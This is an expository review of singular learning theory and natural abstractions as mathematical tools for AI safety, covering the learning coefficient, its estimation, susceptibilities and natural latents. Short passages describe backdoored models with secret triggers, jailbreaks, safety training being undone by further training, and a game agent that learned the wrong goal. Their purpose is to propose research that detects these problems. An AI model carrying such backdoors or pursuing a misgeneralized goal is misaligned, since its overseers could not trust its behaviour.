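| | w₁² + w₂² | w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal settings | one point | two crossing lines |
| Share of the square within 0.0001 of the minimum | 0.008% | 5.6% |
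| λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| m | 1 | 2 |
| λ and m terms at n = 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 2.4 nats |

In the last row, log 10,000 is 9.21. Half of that is 4.61, and subtracting log 9.21, or 2.22, leaves 2.39. Watanabe gives rules that make λ and m easy to find in such cases. A loss equal to a single squared parameter has a λ of 1/2. When losses in separate parameters are added, their coefficients add. When they are multiplied, the product takes the smallest coefficient, and m is the number of losses tied for the smallest.

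The coefficient also depends on what the model is learning. If the tiny network has to learn to halve its input, the optimal settings form smooth curves that don't cross. Then λ is still 1/2, but m is 1 and the penalty rises to 4.6 nats.

By a companion theorem, the Bayesian learner's loss on the next example exceeds the minimum by about λ/n on average. This is because the expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy from n examples to n + 1, and λ log n grows by about λ/n at each step. For the digit network to come within 0.05 nats of the minimum, λ would have to be about 2,500, which is 1% of the value obtained by counting parameters.

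This meets the first of the three tests, since λ is a precise quantity that can be used to answer a practical question about how well a model will predict. But λ is hard to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the known cases. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found exact values for some linear models, and Aoyagi later did so for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. For three-layer networks, exact values are known in some cases and only upper bounds in others. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) showed how to estimate λ without knowing the true distribution, and researchers now use related estimates for large networks.

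### Switching solutions as data accumulate

The formula also applies to separate regions of the parameter space. A region's share of the posterior, the learner's updated probability distribution, is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy.

Suppose region A has the crossing-lines geometry and region B has the bowl, but the lowest loss in A is 0.001 nats per example higher than the lowest in B. After 1,000 examples, A's extra loss is 1 nat and its complexity terms come to 1.5, while B's complexity term is 6.9. If we ignore the bounded terms, the posterior favours A by about 80 to 1, even though A fits worse. After 10,000 examples, the totals are 12.4 for A and 9.2 for B, and the posterior favours B by about 24 to 1. The switch from A to B, called a Bayesian phase transition, happens at about 6,600 examples.

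*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on a network that compresses six features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from them. The weights for each feature form an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network does not encode the sixth feature. In another, all six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

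The network has 18 parameters, so a simple count gives λ = 9. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, which removes one direction and lowers its λ to 8.5. The pentagon also leaves the three parameters of the ignored feature free, so its λ is only 7, but its loss is higher, at 0.069 compared with 0.048 for the hexagon. The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that a theorem about very large samples can be accurate for a few hundred examples, at least in a small model.

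The results were less clear for ordinary training, which uses gradient descent to repeatedly adjust a network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training paused near the same polygon solutions and tended to move from simple, poor ones to complex, better ones, but they never saw it move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They conjecture that each sudden change in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but that the reverse need not hold. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran further tests on small networks. Some recovered known scaling laws, and others deviated from the theory.

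### Where the theorem applies

Watanabe's theorem assumes a Bayesian learner that sees independent examples from one fixed distribution. The parameters must lie in a closed, bounded set, and the loss must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. For networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the loss is not analytic at some parameter settings.

Another condition, relatively finite variance, limits how much the loss varies across examples for settings close to the best one. The condition holds if the model can represent the truth exactly or if the model is regular. It can fail for a singular model that cannot represent the truth, and the free energy may then follow a different formula. Realizability is therefore still a concern, because real language is unlikely to match any network exactly.

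Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that the formula's errors can be enormous for a large network with a realistic amount of data, and that the theorem requires exact singularities. Adding 0.000001 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the earlier example's loss, w₁²w₂², shows the second problem. The best setting becomes a single point with λ = 1, but for 10,000 examples the addition changes the total loss by at most 0.02 nats, so the learner still behaves almost as if λ were 1/2. The theorem remains true, but the new loss looks like a bowl only where its value is within about 10⁻¹² of the minimum, so λ = 1 describes the learner well only once n is around a trillion.

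The larger gap is between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes applying the theory to networks trained by gradient descent as a proposed extension with experimental support. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists the connection between the two among the field's open problems, but notes that some researchers have derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule.

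Closing that gap would not by itself make a network safe. Levine recalls an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept going right. "Go right" and "get the coin" had fitted the training equally well, and more tests of the same kind could not have distinguished them. Under the theory, a Bayesian learner would favour whichever solution had the smaller λ, which need not be the one the designers wanted.

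### Does the theory explain generalization?

Large networks can fit even randomly labelled images, so they could fit real training data in ways that fail on new images. In practice they usually find solutions that generalize. Some introductions to singular learning theory suggested that it explains why. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that it does not, because a small λ need not mean a simple function.

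Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + …,

with one more parameter in each product up to x⁴. Given the single data point f(1) = 1, Skalse says that the learner would favour x⁴ over simpler functions, because x⁴ has a smaller λ. This seems to be a mistake. Once the data cover enough inputs to identify the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for every function the learner can represent. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, so for large n the formula favours the constant.

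A different example makes the point correctly. Suppose a model predicts (1 + w³)x⁴. The function x⁴ needs w = 0, where the loss rises only as w⁶ and λ is 1/6. The zero function needs w = −1, where λ is 1/2. In this model, x⁴ is easier to learn than a function that is always 0. In the discussion under Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory and one of Chen's co-authors, agreed that such models exist. He said that λ measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, not how simple the function is in itself.

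Skalse's deeper complaint is that a learner's preferences come from its prior and from the way its parameters map to functions, and that the theory explains little about either. He calls the generalization theorem "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good results only if the learner's prior suits the world. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that the theory does take the prior and the map into account, since λ depends on both.

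Both are right, as the two-weight network shows. When w₁ and w₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, their product is more likely to be near 0 than near any other value. A learner with a single weight and that lopsided prior would make the same predictions and need the same 2.4 nats. Singular geometry can be used to calculate which functions a network's prior favours, but it does not explain why those functions should be the ones that occur in the world.

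Murfet thought the theory came close to settling how a model with too many parameters could generalize at all, but he agreed that it did not answer why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. The theory reduces this second question to why networks have small learning coefficients on such data. Skalse accepted this account of the disagreement and agreed that the reduction was not trivial.

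Another participant sketched a partial answer. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, a network with four has one more than it needs, and the resulting freedom lowers λ. Data generated by smaller networks should therefore be easier for networks to learn. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network, which is close to what needs explaining.

Skalse prefers to explain generalization directly from the map from parameters to functions. He argues that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones, and that gradient descent works roughly like picking at random among the parameters that fit the data. A critic answered that this is close to the definition of λ, which also measures volume. Skalse also objected that classical theory already guarantees good generalization with unlimited data, so only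 generalization from limited data needs explaining. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how much data the formula needs, and cited the polygon results. He thought the theory was then most useful for explaining phase transitions, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

### Description length and the missing converse

Part of this dispute was about how λ relates to description length, and later work made the connection more exact. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender and receiver who both know a network's architecture. The sender first transmits a parameter setting, rounded to a precision that n examples can justify, and then the data, using a code built for that setting. Settings whose function takes up more of the parameter space get shorter codewords. In the earlier table, a region covering 5.6% of the square needs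 about 4 bits, and one covering 0.008% needs about 14.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent the true distribution, the total length exceeds the ideal length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term. In their experiments, language models with larger estimated learning coefficients were harder to compress.

This is the achievability half of a limit theorem, but some methods can do better than λ log n. Suppose a learner puts half its prior on the hypothesis that the output is exactly 0 and spreads the rest over the two weights. If the output is 0, the learner's total excess log loss never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many examples it sees.

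Jorma Rissanen proved a converse for regular models in 1984, showing that no code can average much less than (d/2) log n nats above the ideal, except for a vanishing share of the possible true parameter values. The singular cases with the smallest excess code length, such as a product of exactly 0, are among those exceptions. Watanabe's formula therefore gives an exact rate for one kind of learner but does not set a limit on every code. On the second test, singular learning theory has a stronger asymptotic theorem than logical induction, but it lacks a full limit theorem in Shannon's sense.

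In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect λ to Solomonoff induction, which weights every program by its length. They construct a single program that picks a parameter setting at random, in finer and finer detail, and generates data from it. The probability this program assigns to any data set is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Since Solomonoff induction includes this program, its total log loss is at most Watanabe's formula plus a constant. This is only an upper bound, and the loss can be lower. If a computer can calculate the true distribution exactly, Solomonoff induction also includes a program that uses it directly. Using that program adds a fixed amount to the loss however large n is, so it eventually gives a tighter bound than any that grows with log n.

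### Programs as singularities

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) use the theory to compare different ways of computing the same thing. They start with ordinary programs for a Turing machine and add noisy ones, in which the machine may misread any symbol of its instructions. The probabilities of misreading vary continuously, so the programs form a space with a loss, and those that give correct answers lie at its minima. The shape of the loss around a program depends on which combinations of misreadings change the output. The minimum is a regular bowl only if every part of the program affects the output independently, which they argue is rare.

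Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different geometry, and a Bayesian learner may prefer one to the other. For example, Murfet and Troiani show that the loss is flatter around a program that corrects its own errors, which puts an upper bound on the program's λ. This matters for alignment because people may want to know how a system reaches its answers as well as what they are. But the theorems are about Bayesian inference over noisy Turing machines, and nobody has proved the same for trained neural networks.

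In September 2026 Levine posed a test case closer to practice. Researchers have analysed networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 4 + 3 is 2 if the clock has five hours, and found that the networks use an understandable method based on waves. Levine asks whether every perfect solution with the smallest λ must use this method, and starts with the case of a five-hour clock and nine hidden neurons. A proof would mean that, for this task, Bayesian learning favours solutions that people can understand.

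## Measuring the learning coefficient in neural networks

Watanabe's coefficient summarises all the optimal settings of a model, but training produces a single setting, and usually not an optimal one. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, therefore defined a version of the coefficient for the neighbourhood of one setting and found a way to estimate it. Researchers have measured this version more often than any quantity from the other four candidates, so it is the best place to look for an engineering consequence.

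### A coefficient for one set of weights

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) considers a small ball around the trained weights w*, in which no weights have a lower loss than w*. The local learning coefficient λ is Watanabe's volume exponent within this ball. Each halving of the tolerated error means that it takes about λ more bits to specify weights within that tolerance.

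Two settings with the same loss can have different local coefficients. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, every point on either axis is optimal. Near w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.5, the loss rises as the square of w₁, so λ is 1/2. Near w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0, it rises as the fourth power of w₂, so more of the nearby settings have almost the same loss, and λ is 1/4.

Nobody can calculate such volumes directly for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling:

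1. Start with a copy of the trained weights w*.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of the n training examples, and change the weights w by (η/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus random noise of variance η. The first term moves the weights downhill, the second pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them wandering.
3. Record the loss and repeat step 2 thousands of times, ignoring the early steps.
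4. Subtract the loss at w* from the average recorded loss and multiply by nβ.

The result is

λ̂ = nβ × [average sampled loss − L(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

A theorem of Watanabe's gives the value of β at which n times the average sampled loss matches the free energy to leading order, nL(w*) + λ log n. Subtracting nL(w*) and dividing by log n leaves λ. The samples are drawn by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

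### How the settings affect the estimate

The user has to choose the step size η, the strength γ of the pull towards w*, the number of steps and how many of them to discard. In practice people also choose nβ.

A simple case shows how much γ can matter. Suppose the loss rises as ½μu² when a weight moves a distance u, where μ is the curvature in that direction. With a perfect sampler, that weight would add ½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ) to the estimate. The table gives the results for 10,000 examples, where nβ is 1,086.

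| Curvature μ | Contribution to true λ | Estimated, γ = 1 | Estimated, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

The estimate leaves out directions that are nearly flat, and γ helps determine which directions count as nearly flat. This can be an advantage, because such slight curvature hardly affects a learner with 10,000 examples, and 0.76 may describe the model better than the true value of 1.5. But the estimate also depends on the value of γ, which the theory does not specify. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the usual compromise of choosing γ so that the samples spread throughout the current minimum without reaching neighbouring ones.

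Lau and colleagues found that the step size mattered most. If it is too small, the sampler spreads out too little and the estimate is too low, while too large a step makes the sampler unstable, so the estimate is too high or the calculation fails. They recommend running the sampler until the recorded loss is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. Weakening the pull towards w* can let the sampler drift to places with a lower loss than w*, which makes the estimate negative. They used γ = 1 for one kind of image classifier and γ = 100 for another, so estimates are only comparable between networks measured with the same settings.

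### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are a good test of the estimator because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues generated 545 of these networks at random, with sizes from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. They ran the estimator at a known optimum and at weights found by ordinary training. In both cases the estimates followed the true values across the whole range.

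This is strong evidence that the sampling can work at scale, though these networks were a favourable case. Another network of the same kind had generated the data, with almost no noise, so the model could represent the truth exactly. The researchers had also developed their advice on sampler settings largely from experience with deep linear networks. And Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among the optimal parameters, while the estimator ran at a randomly chosen optimum. *From Global to Local* (2025) addresses this last problem with a sampler benchmark that includes parameters whose local coefficient differs from the smallest one.

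Lau and colleagues also tested whether the estimate changes when a network's weights are rescaled without affecting its outputs. In a ReLU network, this can be done by dividing one layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the next layer's by 10. Such rescaling changes the curvature of the loss, which has caused trouble for older measures of complexity, but it cannot change λ. The estimate stayed the same across eight orders of magnitude of rescaling. However, the researchers had to adjust the sampler by hand for the rescaling, which nobody could do for an unknown distortion in a real network.

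Estimates for ordinary networks can't be checked against true values, because none are available. A network with 1.9 million parameters, trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, had an estimated coefficient of about 1,000. For a Bayesian learner, that corresponds to an excess loss of about 0.017 nats per image. Counting parameters instead gives 15.5 nats, so the estimate is at least a plausible size.

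Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised accuracy on new images, although the training loss fell to zero in most runs. The coefficient therefore showed a difference that the training loss could not, but accuracy on new images showed it too and takes much less computation to measure. The coefficient also does not set a target, as channel capacity does for a code, because nobody knows how low it could go for a network that still classifies photographs well.

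### Stages of training and a new circuit

The estimate has been more informative about how networks change during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked it in small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Its rises, falls and plateaus divided training into stages, most of which coincided with changes in what the network could do or how it did it. A two-layer language model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and then the parts of a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. These stages were barely visible in the overall training loss.

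*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measured the parts of such a model separately. Each layer of the model had eight attention heads, which are components that carry information forward from earlier text. To get a coefficient for one head, the researchers let the sampler change only that head's weights. They could also calculate the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to see how tightly that text constrained the head.

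Grouping the heads by the shape of these curves over training produced groups that matched the heads' functions. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as continuing a repeated sequence, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many phrases. Two heads that continued repeated sequences had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a higher coefficient on code. Removing each head in turn confirmed that this one contributed more on patterns with punctuation and special characters.

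The refined coefficients also helped to find a circuit, a set of components that work together. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in the two layers might learn to cooperate on complicated multigrams. They measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model, which can learn only simple multigrams. Partway through training, the coefficients on this text fell in the first-layer multigram heads. This was surprising because removing those heads still made the model worse at predicting multigrams.

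The researchers guessed that these heads had stopped completing simple phrases and begun to feed information to heads in the second layer. They tested this by blocking that information from reaching a second-layer head that matched brackets. The block made predictions for nested brackets worse, starting at about the point in training that the researchers had inferred from the coefficients. It had little effect on predictions for brackets without nesting by the end of training.

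This result is one of the best examples of what the learning coefficient offers beyond measures that take less compute. The coefficient suggested that the first-layer heads had changed roles, while removing heads from the finished model had not suggested this. But experiments that blocked information, rather than the coefficient, established the circuit, and the model had about 3 million parameters.

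The stage boundaries also depend somewhat on the settings. For some kinds of text, a fall in the coefficient between steps 6,500 and 8,500 moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000. Wang and colleagues thought this was probably because they had raised nβ from 23 to 30.

### What the sampler measures

Watanabe's theorem concerns a learner that considers every setting of the weights, whereas the sampler stays near one. A low estimate might therefore reflect only the sampler's surroundings and reveal nothing about learning. Lau and colleagues reply that the theorem also holds inside a ball, provided that w* is a minimum there and no equally good setting in the ball has a smaller coefficient. This answers the objection well for the definition but less completely for the estimate, because the sampler uses a soft pull towards w* instead of a ball. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this gives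 the same coefficient for suitable values of γ. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that someone also has to choose the size of the ball.

Networks in the middle of training are usually not at a minimum. Wang and colleagues accept this and claim only that their estimates probably rank the heads correctly, so that a head with a higher estimate also has a higher true coefficient. They do not claim that the values themselves are accurate, and most of their conclusions need only the ranking.

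The sampler can also go too far, which may be a more serious objection. The theorem describes settings whose loss is extremely close to the minimum. If the digit classifier's coefficient is 1,000, the sampled networks' loss is about 0.18 nats per image higher than the trained network's (1,000 divided by nβ). That is a large increase for a network that classified nearly all of its training images correctly, so the samples come from a wider region than the one the theorem describes.

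Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), of the University of California, Los Angeles, found this problem in a much larger model in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters and 154 saved stages of training, predicts the correct closing bracket. They first used interventions to identify the 26 of the model's 144 components that contributed most to this task, and then measured the geometry of the loss around each component.

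With standard settings, the sampler changed each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the pull towards w* was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull. Samples were therefore drawn instead from a region where the model's predictions stayed almost the same.

Inside that region, the estimate measured curvature almost entirely. The first correction for anything beyond curvature was typically 0.03% of the total. The estimate also did not converge, because it counts the directions steeper than a cutoff, and these components had directions of every steepness, with no gap between steep and flat. When Ji and colleagues made the cutoff a hundred times finer, the count grew about fifteenfold. David MacKay had defined an equivalent count, up to a factor of two, in 1992 without using algebraic geometry.

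Ji and colleagues also compared the geometry with each component's importance, measured by how much the predictions changed when they switched it off. At the end of training, the two rankings of the components had a correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in the count were moderately correlated with changes in importance for components outside the bracket circuit (0.47), but hardly correlated for those in it (0.09).

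A simpler measure did much better. Ji and colleagues made a component's output slightly stronger or weaker and measured how sharply the predictions changed. The result had a correlation of 0.98 with the effect of switching the component off. This agreement is not very surprising, since both measurements alter the same output, but it does offer a way to find out which components matter with less computation.

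The study covers only one model and one artificial task. It does not contradict the findings in small transformers, but it weakens the claim that estimates for large models measure singularities. Curvature explained nearly all of the estimate at the scale where this model's predictions stay the same, and standard sampling reaches a scale where the network computes a different function.

### From measuring a network to choosing its data

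Much of the newer work keeps the sampler but measures something other than λ. A susceptibility is the rate at which some property of the sampled networks would change if the training data contained slightly more of a given example. If φ is the property, ℓ the loss on that example and L the average training loss, then

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. Let φ be the loss on a benchmark, and suppose that the sampled networks that do unusually well on the example also do unusually well on the benchmark. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, so giving the example more weight should lower the benchmark loss. Nobody has to retrain the network to make this prediction.

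The closely related Bayesian influence functions measure the effect of giving one training example more weight. Classical influence functions estimate this effect by inverting the Hessian of the loss, which has no inverse if the loss has flat directions. Bayesian influence functions use sampling instead, which gives them an advantage for singular models.

*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities for neural networks and applied them to a model with 3 million parameters, where they separated groups of attention heads with known functions. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in a model with 14 million parameters. About half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for finding concepts inside networks. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

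*Patterning* (2026) uses the same calculation in reverse, to choose data that will produce a desired change. In a small language model, reweighting the training text made the circuit for repeated sequences form earlier or later. In another experiment, networks could learn either of two algorithms for checking brackets, and the researchers selected between them by targeting their local learning coefficients. The second experiment used λ directly to influence how a network solves a problem, though only on an artificial task.

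*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones. Many reward models prefer long or heavily formatted answers regardless of their content. The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this bias by pairing good answers with bad ones. The longer or more formatted answer is the good one in Easy pairs and the bad one in Hard pairs.

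Wang and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model. One target used three difficulty levels (Easy, Normal and Hard). Another used the same levels for each of five subject areas. The table shows accuracy in percent, including on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| | Original data | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
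| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The three-part target cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17 and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Giving less weight to pairs with long preferred answers worked far worse. The weights also transferred to models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, raising accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but the gain was only 2.8 points in a model from a different family.

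The weights also helped the researchers explain a side effect. The new model had become much worse at recognising when a question was safe to answer, and its accuracy on Easy pairs of this kind had fallen by 44 points. They traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. When they restored the normal weights of those pairs, the fall shrank to 13 points and the model kept its improvement on Hard pairs.

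Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each target then required another training run. A rival method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model and needs no training. Its best reported gain on Hard pairs, on a different model, was 13.2 points, close to the 14.2 points here. The sampling method therefore doesn't yet have a clear advantage in results, although it can work on any bias a benchmark can measure, and its weights show which data caused a problem.

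This work comes closest to an engineering consequence, because researchers used their measurements to change a practical training run. But the calculation does not use λ, and the covariance formula is a general result that physicists and statisticians had long used. Singular learning theory contributes a proof that the estimated susceptibilities converge to the right values under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues say that the sampler's relation to the intended distribution is "not under good theoretical control". They also changed the weights far more than the formula's small-change assumption allows, so the success of the larger change is an experimental finding that the theory did not predict.

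### Proposed uses for safety

Timaeus said it would focus in 2025 on techniques that could make current and near-future frontier models safer. Reducing a reward model's preference for long answers is a modest example, since developers use reward models to shape how AI systems behave. Researchers have also proposed using the local geometry to address three problems that are more serious.

One proposal is to measure how easily further training could undo a model's safety training. If weights that produce the old, unsafe behaviour are common near the trained ones, a small amount of training might bring it back. Another is to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. The model might rely on different weights for inputs with the trigger than for ordinary inputs, so the sampler's changes to those weights might affect its behaviour on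 the two differently. The same reasoning suggests looking for models that are unusually vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training.

None of the studies discussed so far demonstrates any of these uses. The coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a network but, as Ji and colleagues note, it cannot identify which computation has changed. To test the first proposal, researchers could take several models that behave equally safely, predict from their geometry which would lose their safety training soonest, and then train them further to check. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than one based on curvature alone.

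## Natural abstractions and concepts that translate between minds

The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the concepts a network learns, which the learning coefficient does not identify. It holds that very different minds, including people and AI systems, will arrive at much the same concepts if they learn about the same world. John Wentworth proposed the hypothesis after his search for exact definitions of goals and values led him to the subject. He and David Lorell have since built a mathematical theory to support it, with an exact condition under which one mind's concept must be a function of another's.

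### Two separate claims

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of a system's details and keeps what is useful for prediction. An engineer can describe a computer chip by the voltages at certain points and ignore the individual electrons, and a programmer can ignore the voltages too.

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan distinguish two of the research programme's claims that people sometimes conflate. The first is that many kinds of minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that natural abstractions consist of redundant information, meaning information that several parts of a system carry at once. Minds might converge on the same concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, and theorems about redundancy could be correct even if minds did not converge.

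The informal case for convergence is that most details have no predictable effects at a distance. A mouse fleeing from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction but can ignore its individual hairs, because noise soon drowns out their effects. Other animals near the cat can ignore the hairs for the same reason. This does not show that minds will settle on exactly the same concepts. One mind might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only some weighted sum of the two. Changing the weights slightly would give a slightly different concept, so there could be a continuous range of possible concepts. The hypothesis is that in practice minds use a roughly discrete set.

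If that is right, researchers can expect to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify what they want. Otherwise, they may have to train AI systems to use human concepts. But it is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. In one discussion, a critic asked what would count as strong evidence against it, since examples of systems that use different concepts did not seem to. To answer that well, researchers need to define when two concepts are the same, which the mathematics is meant to do.

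### What makes a latent variable natural

A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observed data. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

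The answer uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits that the observables still share.
- **Redundancy:** each observable determines Λ by itself. The errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one of them.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Suppose two strings of 20 random bits have the same first ten bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared ten bits are a natural latent because anyone can read them from either string and they account for everything the strings have in common. The first nine bits are not a natural latent because the strings also share the tenth, and neither are the first eleven bits of one string, because the eleventh can't be determined from the other string.

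Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any sizeable region, so temperature is redundant across the gas. Once the temperature is known, the positions and velocities of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region.

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Take a random bit and a copy that noise flips 11% of the time. The two share about 0.5 bits of information. A constant latent explains none of it, so its mediation error is 0.5 bits. Using the original bit as the latent removes that error, but the noisy copy still leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the original. No other function of the two bits has a smaller total error, so no fact that can be learned from each bit separately explains their correlation.

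### Why a natural latent translates

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observables determines any variable that they encode redundantly. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ can be calculated from either one alone. Given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two calculations of Λ′ are independent too. But they always give the same answer, and two independent quantities can only do that if the answer never varies. Λ therefore determines Λ′.

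Alice's latent is redundant if it is natural, and Bob's latent mediates if it explains all the connections between the observables. When both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two carry exactly the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other latent has this guarantee. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially explains whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁, which is one redundancy condition. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which is the other.

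In Shannon's terms, the theorem has an achievability half and a converse. The converse is less forceful than Shannon's because it relies on hypothetical minds unlike any real one. In the gas example, Bob's latent would be the position and velocity of every molecule in one region. If Alice only needs to communicate with minds that have limited memory, other latents might also be safe. Wentworth and Lorell say their result holds "absent further constraints", and nobody has worked out which constraints describe realistic minds.

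### Two batches of coin flips

The theorem also works approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly, because the batches are independent once it is known. The median is nearly redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch can usually tell which side won in the first, unless the coin is close to fair. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem's bound is twice this amount, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

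Wentworth and Lorell leave a better bound as an exercise. If the bias is known, the second batch adds nothing about which side won in the first. Therefore

H(median | bias) = H(median | bias, second batch) ≤ H(median | second batch) = 0.058 bits.

The true value is about 0.041 bits, so even the looser guarantee is within a factor of three. The argument works for any rival variable that mediates exactly, and a rival that uses the second batch as its latent reaches 0.058. In this case the achievability half and the converse give the same number, which depends only on Carol's model.

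The median is not a natural latent, however, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits that the two batches share. The bias explains everything they share, but it fails the redundancy condition as stated above because it has endless digits, and no number of flips can determine them all. Alice has to either round the bias or use a looser definition of redundancy.

### How the bounds grow

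Wentworth and Lorell's general bound grows in proportion to the number of observables. If each observable added 0.058 bits, the bound would exceed 1 bit with eighteen of them, making it too loose to guarantee anything about a yes-or-no quantity like the median. The real loss may be much smaller, but the theorem does not prove this.

The remedy is to group the observables. A single roll of a die reveals little about the die's bias, so 1,000 separate rolls are a poor choice of observables. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 each give a good estimate of the bias, and the bound then covers only two observables. Grouping works well when the rolls are interchangeable. In a photograph or a page of text, someone has to decide which parts belong together, and that choice can affect which latents exist.

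### A theorem lost and recovered

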